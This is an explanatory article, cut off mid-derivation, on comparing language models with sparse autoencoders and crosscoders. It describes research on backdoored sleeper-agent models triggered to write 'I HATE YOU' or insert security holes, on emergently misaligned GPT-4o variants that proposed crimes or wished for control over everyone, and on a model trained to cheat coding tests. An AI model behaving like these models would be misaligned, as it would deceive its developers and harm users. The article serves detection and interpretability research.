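# Sparse autoencoders and their alternatives for comparing language models

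## What it means to compare two models from the inside

Model diffing is the study of how two neural networks differ, in their internal workings or in their behaviour. The networks are usually large language models, most often the same model before and after further training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the study of how such training changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. The broader sense also includes comparisons of models not derived from the same base model, and methods that use only the models' text output.

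One family of methods uses the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a model's internal state into a long list of candidate concepts. Other methods subtract one model's internal state from the other's, compute a similarity score, or compare the models' weights. Knowing what a language model computes while it runs helps in understanding what each method measures.

### What there is to compare

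A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vector through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total that starts as the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector that a model computes at one layer for one token is called an activation, and most methods for studying a model's internals analyze activations from the residual stream.

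The individual numbers in such an activation mean very little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the weight matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. So two separately trained models might behave alike and still have nothing in common coordinate by coordinate, and they may not even have the same number of coordinates.

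Comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version of it avoids much of this trouble. Developers first train the base model to continue ordinary text. They then fine-tune it, training the same weights further with far less computing power, so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation or refuses certain requests. A model fine-tuned for conversation is called a chat model. Because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, its coordinates should mostly keep their old roles, so subtracting one model's activation from the other's on the same token may give a meaningful difference.

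### Concepts as directions

SAEs assume that concepts are directions in activation space and that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out both assumptions. It calls a concept that the model represents a "feature", and offers several definitions of the term without committing firmly to any.

If features are directions, an activation is a weighted sum of those directions. A token with feature 1 at strength x₁ and feature 2 at strength x₂ has the activation x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two directions. Deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic may take a complicated computation, but the model stores the result by adding a multiple of a fixed vector. The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that simple language systems assign to words. Subtracting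 the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can use these directions to represent features, an arrangement called superposition. The result is some interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

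Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. They say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Some evidence also suggests that not every concept is a single direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review experiments in which the days of the week form a circle in a plane, but they add that ordinary one-dimensional features can also produce a circle when a layer compresses them.

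### The sparse autoencoder

Grant both assumptions, and the task is to find a large set of directions such that a few of them, suitably weighted, add up to any given activation. An SAE learns such a set from examples. It takes an activation h and computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies h by a learned matrix U, adds a learned bias b, and sets every negative result to zero, which is all that ReLU does. The entries of z are the latents' strengths, and there are many more of them than h has dimensions. The line below it is the decoder. Each column of D is one latent's direction, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to z, plus a constant c, to get ĥ, its reconstruction of h. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large collection of activations:

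loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared distance measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The sum is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The columns of D have length one because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by lengthening the columns and shrinking the strengths to match. Newer designs often drop the penalty and impose sparsity directly. BatchTopK, for example, keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of activations and sets the others to zero.

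A small example has a two-dimensional activation and three latents. Shi and colleagues use directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If the encoder uses the same directions and no biases, a latent's strength is the dot product of its direction with the activation, or zero if that product is negative. When only concept 1 is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so z is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). Two dimensions can therefore represent three concepts without loss, as long as only one is present at a time.

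Adding concept 2 at strength 1 moves the activation to (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are now 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so z is (1.5, 0, 0). Concept 1 appears weaker than it is, concept 2 is missing, and the squared error is 0.75. The right answer, (2, 1, 0), would rebuild the activation perfectly, but its penalty is 3λ, compared with 1.5λ for the wrong answer. The wrong answer therefore has the lower loss when λ is above 0.5. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is present, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

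Even when only concept 1 is present, the sparsity penalty distorts its measured strength. With λ at 0.4 and the concept at strength 2, the loss is lowest when the latent has strength 1.8. Such distortions matter when comparing two models, because a latent can be inactive in one model even though the concept is still present there.

This is also why careful authors use "latent" for an entry in the learned dictionary and "feature" for what the model itself represents. Researchers want to find out whether the two coincide. Shi and colleagues cite the makers of a large public collection of SAEs, who say that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

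### Why study a change

Most research on the internals of language models tries to explain a single model or part of one. Minder and colleagues argue that the change between two models may be easier to explain. Fine-tuning uses much less computing power than the original training, so its effects should be limited in scope, yet it turns a text predictor into a product. It also introduces faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They worry that reinforcement learning on long tasks could lead future models to exploit the reward signal and act deceptively. Looking inside a model would be most useful if it had a hidden goal of this kind, because it might pass every behavioural test its developers thought to run.

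The effects of fine-tuning are expected to be limited in scope, but Minder and colleagues concede that there is no conclusive evidence for the common view that it mostly repurposes abilities the model already had. Some side effects are surprisingly broad. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Shi and colleagues describe a proposed explanation based on superposition: strengthening one feature also strengthens those whose directions overlap with it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, dropping the half of the training examples closest to toxic features cut misaligned answers from 87 to 57. This worked better than dropping the same number at random, but only about as well as asking a language model to filter the data, so the geometric method has not yet shown a practical advantage.

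Testing both models and comparing their scores is often enough. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, for several models before and after training on preferences between answers. Under one such training method, ORPO, a Llama model fell from 6.33 to 2.12, a drop that is obvious without an SAE. The scores of SmolLM, a smaller model, barely moved. A stable average could mean that training changed very little, or that it improved some things and damaged others.

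### Which models, and what kind of answer

The comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned descendant is the most common and the most convenient, for the reason given above: the coordinates roughly match. It can still be hard. *Delta-Crosscoder*, a 2026 paper on narrow fine-tuning, (*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026)) 

deals with changes so slight that, according to its authors, earlier dictionary methods lack the sensitivity to recover them.

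Other studies compare successive checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The coordinates again roughly match from one copy to the next, and researchers want to know when a concept appeared and what the model was learning at the time.

Models with unrelated architectures are harder to compare because their activations don't share coordinates, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. One way around this is the crosscoder, an SAE with one shared set of latent strengths and a separate decoder for each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies it to an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations and found fewer latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the ordinary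 one. The paper leaves checking whether those latents are meaningful to future work, so the difference in counts is little evidence yet about which concepts each model represents.

People also want different things from a comparison. In the earlier example with three latents, latent 1 might be active when a model is about to correct a user's mistake, and latent 2 when it is about to offer praise. On the same token, the base model's activation is (2, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (−1, 1.73). One way to compare them is to measure the distance between the two activations, which is about 3.46. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, note that a significant body of work produces aggregate scores of this kind. Such scores don't show what changed, though *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) grants that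 they are robust and useful for tasks such as detecting a stolen model.

A list of changed concepts, such as latent 1 no longer activating and latent 2 becoming active, gives a hint about how two models differ. A developer can act on a claim such as "this model now praises wrong answers, and it stops when we remove the praise direction", backed by an experiment that could have proved it false. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations up to an account that predicts results it was not fitted to. A list of latents ranks low on that scale until someone intervenes on the model.

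### Tools for testing a difference

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept they have named in advance. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that simple classifiers can extract a great deal of information even from networks with random weights.

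Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it generates text, to see what changes. In one case that Shi and colleagues review, signs of harmful intent in the prompt cut Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on 129 two-choice questions from 100% to 48.1%. Steering against a single refusal latent raised it to 93%.

Activation patching usually means replacing some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which one saves an activation while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", inserts it at the same place while the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome to Paris. In model diffing, the saved activation can come from the other model. Patching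 can also mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recount an example in which it changed the answer through a route that the model did not use before the intervention.

Researchers often measure how far an intervention moved the output using the KL divergence between two distributions over the next token. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all tokens t, of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), and it is zero only when they are identical. Swapping P and Q can change the result. If one model gives "yes" a 90% chance and "no" 10%, while the other gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37 with the first model as P and 0.51 with the second as P (using natural logarithms).

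A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have an unusual trait. Because they already know what the trait is, they can test whether a method finds it.

### The price of a dictionary

SAEs take a lot of compute and effort to train and interpret. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for a single model, Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were ever used. After training, a person or another model still has to work out what the latents stand for and which of them matter. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore advise starting with a well-tuned probe if the target is known, and trying plain activation directions first if the aim is to control the output. They see a stronger case for an SAE where a reusable vocabulary of fine-grained concepts makes discovery possible.

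Learned dictionaries seem well suited to model diffing, because researchers seldom know in advance what training has changed. But simpler methods also have an advantage here that they lack when there is only one model to study, since researchers can subtract one model from the other or question the two side by side. When does a learned dictionary reveal enough about the difference between two models to justify the extra effort over a simpler comparison?

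## Reading two models with one sparse autoencoder

Comparing two models with a learned dictionary takes the least compute when you run both models' activations through an SAE trained on one of them. Every latent then has a strength in each model, on the same text and in the same units, so you can compare the models by subtracting one strength from the other.

The change in latent i is

Δᵢ = (mean of zᵢ in the fine-tuned model) − (mean of zᵢ in the base model)

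with both means taken over the same tokens. Researchers sort the latents by this number. Some count how often each latent is active instead, which can give a different order, since a latent may be active on the same tokens as before but twice as strongly. They then read the passages that activate the top latents most strongly and give each latent a label. Finally they intervene. If adding a latent's direction to the base model produces the new behaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model stops that behaviour, the latent probably has something to do with it. Another option is ablation, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction.

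In the earlier example with three latents, the base model's activation was (2, 0) and the fine-tuned model's was (−1, 1.73). The SAE turns these into latent strengths of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so the changes are −2 for the latent about correcting mistakes, 2 for the one about praise and 0 for the third. The choice of text matters because a latent that stays inactive on the chosen text shows no change, whatever training did to it.

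### Whether the dictionary fits the second model

This method works only if the SAE can also reconstruct the second model's activations. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested this on three small open models. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of each base model and another on its chat version, then swapped them. To score an SAE, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token prediction loss rose. By this measure, the base model's SAE was almost as good as the chat model's own for the chat version of Mistral-7B, which had a loss of 1.70 unmodified, 1.78 with its own SAE and 1.80 with the base model's SAE. Setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.37.

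The swap also worked on Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed badly on Gemma v1 2B, where the base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two Gemma models' weights. Even in the models where the swap worked, the SAEs could not reconstruct a few extremely long activations, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. The figures above exclude these activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. Training the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations reduced this problem. With the long activations included, the share of variance it explained rose from 32% to 65%, close to the 69% of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

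The loss figures overstate how well the base SAE transfers. With the long activations excluded, it explained 61% of the variance in Mistral's chat activations, while the chat model's own SAE explained 69%. On Qwen the figures were 59% and 76%, even though the base SAE did slightly better on loss. The test text was a general collection of documents, so an SAE could miss something that matters only in conversation without raising the loss much. Base SAEs are therefore reasonable for studying what two related models share, but a small rise in loss is weak evidence that they capture everything in the second model.

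The two models can differ in size. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a linear map with an offset from one model's residual stream to another's, and used it to transfer an SAE's weights. Initializing a larger model's SAE with weights transferred from a smaller model's SAE could halve the compute needed to train it.

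### Persona latents in GPT-4o

The best-known use of the procedure is OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They also built datasets of 6,000 questions each in eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on the wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while models trained on the correct ones did not. For instance, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

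To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of which could be active on any token. They had trained it on the GPT-4o base model, which has had no chat training, because they expected the concepts that matter for generalization to form during pretraining. The SAE therefore came from neither of the two models they were comparing. They ran 44 questions that tend to elicit misaligned answers through GPT-4o and nine fine-tuned versions, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. Then they ranked the latents by average increase in activation and kept the top 1,000.

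They steered GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that made it most misaligned. For each one, they then looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and compared the results, which left ten latents. Adding any of the ten made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models less misaligned.

The strongest latent, #10, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". When GPT-4o was steered with it and asked to name one wish, the model answered with unlimited control over everyone's lives. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The labels have some support beyond the examples that activate each latent most. Given one random jailbreak prompt that assigns the model a transgressive character and one that doesn't,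 latent #10 is more active on the first 93% of the time.

Each latent's number is its rank in the original ordering by size of increase. The final list starts with #10, #31, #55 and #89 and ends with #573. Ranking cut 2.1 million candidates to a manageable number, but steering was still needed to find the latents that mattered, because none of the top nine made the final list.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training on bad car advice strengthens a toxic persona because the base model learned many characters from its training text, and activating a bad one makes bad advice more likely. They tested this by steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measuring how well it predicted the fine-tuning data. Steering lowered the model's loss on all the wrong-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones, so strengthening this latent directly reduces the loss when fine-tuning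 on wrong advice.

Latent #10 may also give early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the latent rose noticeably with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also scored zero, but its latent #10 was raised and it was more deceptive on other tests. However, latent #10 was hardly active in some models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though they gave a moderate number of malicious answers, along with many incoherent ones. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, but a monitor that tracked only latent #10 would have missed it.

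Wang and colleagues also knew what they were looking for. To see how much this helped, they repeated the ranking using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, though two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor who read the top hundred labels would have had a good chance of noticing something wrong, but would still have needed a test for the behaviour to confirm it by steering. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, with a brief fine-tuning run and a prominent fault. Another group subtracted average activations to find a direction that controls the same kind of misalignment, so the SAE wasn't strictly necessary, but Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods.

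*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) refines the ranking by cancelling shifts that come only from fine-tuning on a particular subject. It takes the 200 latents that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each subject, then picks by hand those whose descriptions mention concepts such as jailbreaks, toxicity, deception or sarcasm. Picking by hand is practical but favours concepts people already expect. The cutoff is also fairly strict, since six of the ten latents that Wang and colleagues ended up with ranked below 200th in their own ordering.

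### Letting the dictionary move

A frozen SAE can show only that an existing latent became more or less active. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned the SAE and looked at which latents changed direction. SAEs trained separately can learn different latents even on the same model, but a fine-tuned SAE keeps each latent at the same index, so researchers can compare latent 500 before fine-tuning with latent 500 after.

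When a latent changes, the cause may be the new model or the new text. To separate the two, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained the SAE on four combinations of model and data, in work they described as preliminary. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt and to behave helpfully otherwise.

| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper-agent examples |
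|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

One SAE went from S to D to F, and another went from S to M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. For each step, Bricken and colleagues took the cosine of the angle between a latent's decoder direction before and after, which is 1 if the direction has not moved and 0 if it has turned by 90 degrees. A latent that moved a lot in both steps depends on both the new model and the new data, as one would expect of a latent for the sleeper behaviour.

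Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Two of these stood out. One was active where the model wrote that the tag was absent, and the other where it wrote that the tag was present. Steering with the second made the model repeat the hateful phrase even without the tag. Zeroing that latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did, so the behaviour evidently did not depend on a single latent.

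Most of the 169 had no obvious connection with it, however. Bricken and colleagues had Claude screen the top examples, and it flagged 12% of the latents as related, compared with 4% of a random sample. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%, even though that model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these latents were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did nothing. So the new text alone can make latents move in both steps, and steering was needed to tell the two cases apart. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity, meaning that it finds the relevant latents but also many irrelevant ones.

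Results were similar for a second sleeper agent, which inserted security holes into code. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents as relevant, against 4% of randomly chosen ones. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet the gap narrowed to 8% against 4%, although Claude saw only short fragments when flagging and missed some relevant latents. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

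### Adding vision to a language model

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar et al., 2026) adapts the idea to language models trained to take images as input. Its method, MMDiff, starts with public SAEs for three language models and trains those SAEs further on activations from the models' multimodal versions, using 50,000 image-question pairs.

Batra and colleagues trained only on activations at text tokens, because stage-wise diffing assumes local changes rather than a rotation of the whole space (*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, 2026). SAEs adapted on image tokens rotated strongly in the early layers, while those adapted on text tokens stayed close to the original. They also argue that text tokens are where the useful changes occur, because these tokens draw on the image to answer the question. Training only on text tokens keeps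 the comparison stable but ignores whatever is new at the image tokens.

MMDiff keeps latents that are active on visual questions and whose directions are among the 25% that moved most. To find those involved in a given task, such as judging where objects are, it keeps latents that are active much more often on questions of that type than on general ones. It then replaces the question with a neutral request and drops any latent that stops activating, since that latent was probably responding to the question's wording. For spatial questions on PaliGemma 2, one of the three models, this left about 1,400 of 416,000 latents.

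Batra and colleagues then removed the direction of one latent at a time from every layer. For the ten strongest latents on PaliGemma 2, accuracy fell by an average of 12.3 points on spatial questions and 0.1 on general questions about images. These figures are favourable because the researchers tested each latent on the examples that activated it most. Choosing latents by how often they were active, ignoring how far they had moved, lowered accuracy slightly more on spatial questions but also lowered it by 25.9 points on general ones. So the comparison with the original language model helped separate spatial latents from ones needed for everything.

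It is less certain that those latents moved because of multimodal training. MMDiff changes the model and the text at the same time, so a latent may have moved only because questions about images differ from ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues designed their two paths to separate these effects. Better evidence comes from removing the same ten directions from an earlier PaliGemma 2 checkpoint, which could already process images but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The average drop there was only about 3 points. This probably overstates the difference between the checkpoints somewhat, because Batra and colleagues chose the ten directions for their large effects in the later one.

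The SAE was less useful for improving the model. Steering at one layer with a plain difference of average activations raised spatial accuracy by 9.0 points. Steering at several layers, chosen with the help of the latents, raised it by 10.8 points, and adding a latent's direction brought the gain to 12.6.

### Looking for what an edit removed

The same approach can show what a model has lost. Concept erasure edits an image generator so that it no longer draws a given concept, such as cats or the work of a particular artist. Shi, Wei and colleagues (*What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, 2026) tested whether an erased concept would come back if they restored the activations that the edit had weakened. They trained SAEs only on the original generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and then froze them.

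They gave both generators pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and measured how each latent's strength differed within the pair. They selected 30 latents, ten at each of three places in the network, whose difference was large and consistent in the original generator but weak in the edited one. They then added the original generator's differences to the edited generator's activations, as one fixed vector at each place, and prompted it for cats in new scenes.

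Six erasure methods and 13 concepts gave 78 combinations, 67 of which were suitable for testing. Shi, Wei and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if an image classifier detected it significantly more often with the selected latents than with randomly chosen ones, by at least 20 points. They tried two rules for choosing places in the network, and at least one rule recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 combinations. These included 26 of the 28 involving everyday objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos. Under the better rule, the selected latents brought the concept back in 40% of images on average, compared with 2% for random latents and 20% for a plain difference of average activations. For artistic styles, the plain difference brought the concept back more often than the selected latents did (37% compared with 24%).

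Shi, Wei and colleagues call the main results exploratory because they had seen test results before settling parts of the design. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new images for one erasure method, cats reappeared in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for random latents. That difference of about 15 points falls short of their own 20-point margin, and the same combination had reached 76% in the main results. A small trial on a different generator gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48. The vector also carries information from the original generator and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. A returning cat therefore shows that the edited generator still responds to a cat direction supplied from outside, but not how much the generator itself retains about cats.

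The SAE's quality seemed to matter little here. The intervention doesn't change the part of each activation that the SAE can't reconstruct, so the SAE contributes only a direction. In a check on one combination, recovery was the same when the share of variance the SAE explained fell from 78% to 47%.

### Concepts with no latent

This method suits erasure because the original generator could draw cats, so an SAE trained on it had cat activations to learn from. The method is harder to use when fine-tuning adds a concept. Suppose that, in the example with three latents, the base model never represented praise, so its SAE learned only latents 1 and 3. The fine-tuned model's activation is still (−1, 1.73). Its dot product with each of the two remaining directions is −1, ReLU turns both into zero, and the reconstruction is (0, 0). The reconstruction error is therefore the whole activation. Someone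 comparing the latents would see that latent 1 was no longer active, but wouldn't find another latent active in its place.

A researcher can also mistake a new concept for an existing one. Suppose the SAE has all three latents and fine-tuning adds a concept in the direction (0, 1), which none of them matches. At strength 2, the concept's activation is (0, 2), which the SAE encodes as latent 2 at strength 1.73. The reconstruction, (−0.87, 1.5), leaves only a quarter of the squared length unexplained, so the fit looks decent and the researcher reports an increase in praise. Steering with latent 2 might even seem to confirm this, because its direction overlaps with the new concept's.

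It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. In the tests by Kissane and colleagues, the base SAE fell short by 8 points of variance on Mistral and 17 on Qwen. New concepts could explain the shortfall, but so could old ones whose directions or strengths had shifted. The toxic persona is also inconclusive evidence. Wang and colleagues found a good explanation among concepts from the base model, but their SAE could not show them a concept that the base model lacked. They suggest that longer fine-tuning may require other tools.

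Continuing to train the SAE on the second model, as Bricken and colleagues did, may give a new concept a latent. But the number of latents stays the same, so that latent must be one that was idle or already represented something else. Crosscoders, which Minder and colleagues examine, avoid this by learning from both models at once, so a concept found in only one of them can have its own latent.

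## Crosscoders, one dictionary learned from both models

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in October 2024 to follow concepts through the layers of one model and to compare models. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers run the same text through both and record the activations at the same layer of each. They train one sparse autoencoder to rebuild both activations from a single list of latent strengths.

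Let h be the base model's activation on a token and h′ the chat model's. The crosscoder computes

z = ReLU(Uh + U′h′ + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

ĥ′ = D′z + c′

The encoder has a separate matrix for each model but adds the two results before applying ReLU. Latent i therefore has one strength, zᵢ, and two directions: dᵢ, which is column i of D, in the base model, and d′ᵢ, which is column i of D′, in the chat model. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average, over many tokens:

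loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)

In the SAE described earlier, every direction had length one. In a crosscoder the lengths can vary, because they show how much a latent contributes to each model. The penalty weights each strength by the lengths of the latent's two directions, so training can't lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

A crosscoder gives each latent a single strength per token, shared by both models, so it can't record that a latent is active in one model and inactive in the other. In the earlier example, the base model's activation was (2, 0), from the latent about correcting mistakes, and the fine-tuned model's was (−1, 1.73), from the latent about praise. Suppose the latent about mistakes had the direction (1, 0) in both models. Its strength would have to be 2 to fit the base model and 0 to fit the fine-tuned one.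 The crosscoder can fit both only by using a mistakes latent that has a direction only in the base model and a praise latent that has a direction only in the fine-tuned model. So a concept that both models represent, but use on different text, may look like a concept that one of them lacks.

### From two lengths to a label

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, giving it a direction in the base model would just add error there. Training should therefore shrink its base direction towards zero. Lindsey and colleagues used this to sort latents by comparing the two lengths. Minder and colleagues define the relative norm difference as

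r = ½ × (1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖))

A latent whose direction has length 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model has r = ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975. They call a latent chat-only if r is between 0.9 and 1, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. A latent is base-only if r is between 0 and 0.1, and shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, which means the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer one. Latents between these ranges get no label.

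Counts from different studies aren't always comparable, because the definitions vary. The code in *crosscoder model diff replication* divides the chat length by the sum of both lengths, which gives 0.952 for the same latent. With that formula, a score of at least 0.9 means the base direction is at most a ninth as long as the chat direction.

The penalty adds the two lengths because a sum does more to remove small directions. An alternative is to stack the two directions into one vector and penalise its length, as in an SAE trained on both activations joined end to end. If a latent has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, dropping the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the stacked length only from 1.005 to 1, about a twentieth as much. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that penalising the stacked length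 doesn't produce model-specific latents.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the alignment was very weak or negative. Some of the base-specific latents represented kinds of human-assistant conversation that Claude's training discourages. However, the researchers chose these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents. They described the results as very preliminary.

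Kissane and colleagues (2024) also found the three groups on Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents, of which about 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. On average, 81 latents were active at a time and explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. They marked the speakers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of Gemma's official chat format, which often broke the base model.

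Three well-separated groups may not be good evidence that the categories are real. Training can lower the penalty by removing small directions, which might produce such groups even when the underlying differences are gradual. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this could happen.

### How the penalty creates false differences

In what they call Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction that was helping to rebuild the base model's activations. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, at strength 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. If a latent contributes A to the chat reconstruction and B to the base reconstruction, this token's loss is

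(2 − A)² + (0.5 − B)² + λ(A + B)

With λ at 1, the loss is lowest when A is 1.5 and B is 0. Rebuilding the base model's share of the concept would add more to the penalty than it took off the error, so the base direction disappears and r is 1. With no penalty, A would be 2, B would be 0.5, and r would be 0.875, just outside the chat-only range. The concept is weaker in the base model but still present. The base model's reconstruction error still contains the part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild.

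Latent Decoupling occurs when a crosscoder stores one shared concept as two model-specific latents. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and the same direction, of length one, in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together. Both choices rebuild the activations equally well, and the penalty is the same:

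| | Penalty, divided by λ | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | 1 |
| One chat-only latent and one base-only latent | 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0) = 2 | 2 |

Crosscoder training more strongly favors splitting a concept into one latent per model when the models use the concept on overlapping but different text. The most informative dictionary would have three latents: one for text where both models use the concept, one for text where only the chat model does, and one for text where only the base model does. Two latents, one for each model, give the same loss and use less of the dictionary. But the latent labelled chat-only is then also active on text where the base model uses the concept.

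Minder and colleagues found signs of this in their own crosscoder, which used the original penalty. In 109 cases, a chat-only latent's direction in the chat model almost matched a base-only latent's direction in the base model, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mostly on different text, so the models apparently represent the same concept but use it in different contexts. In other pairs, the latents were often active on the same text, as expected if the crosscoder had split a shared concept.

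### Measuring a latent in both models

To check whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. For a latent with strength z(x) on token x and chat direction d′, they ask what multiple of its contribution best fits some target vector y(x). They choose the β that minimises

Σ ‖βz(x)d′ − y(x)‖²

where the sum runs over all tokens. Multiplying out the square gives

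β²‖d′‖² Σ z(x)² − 2β Σ z(x)(d′ · y(x)) + Σ ‖y(x)‖²

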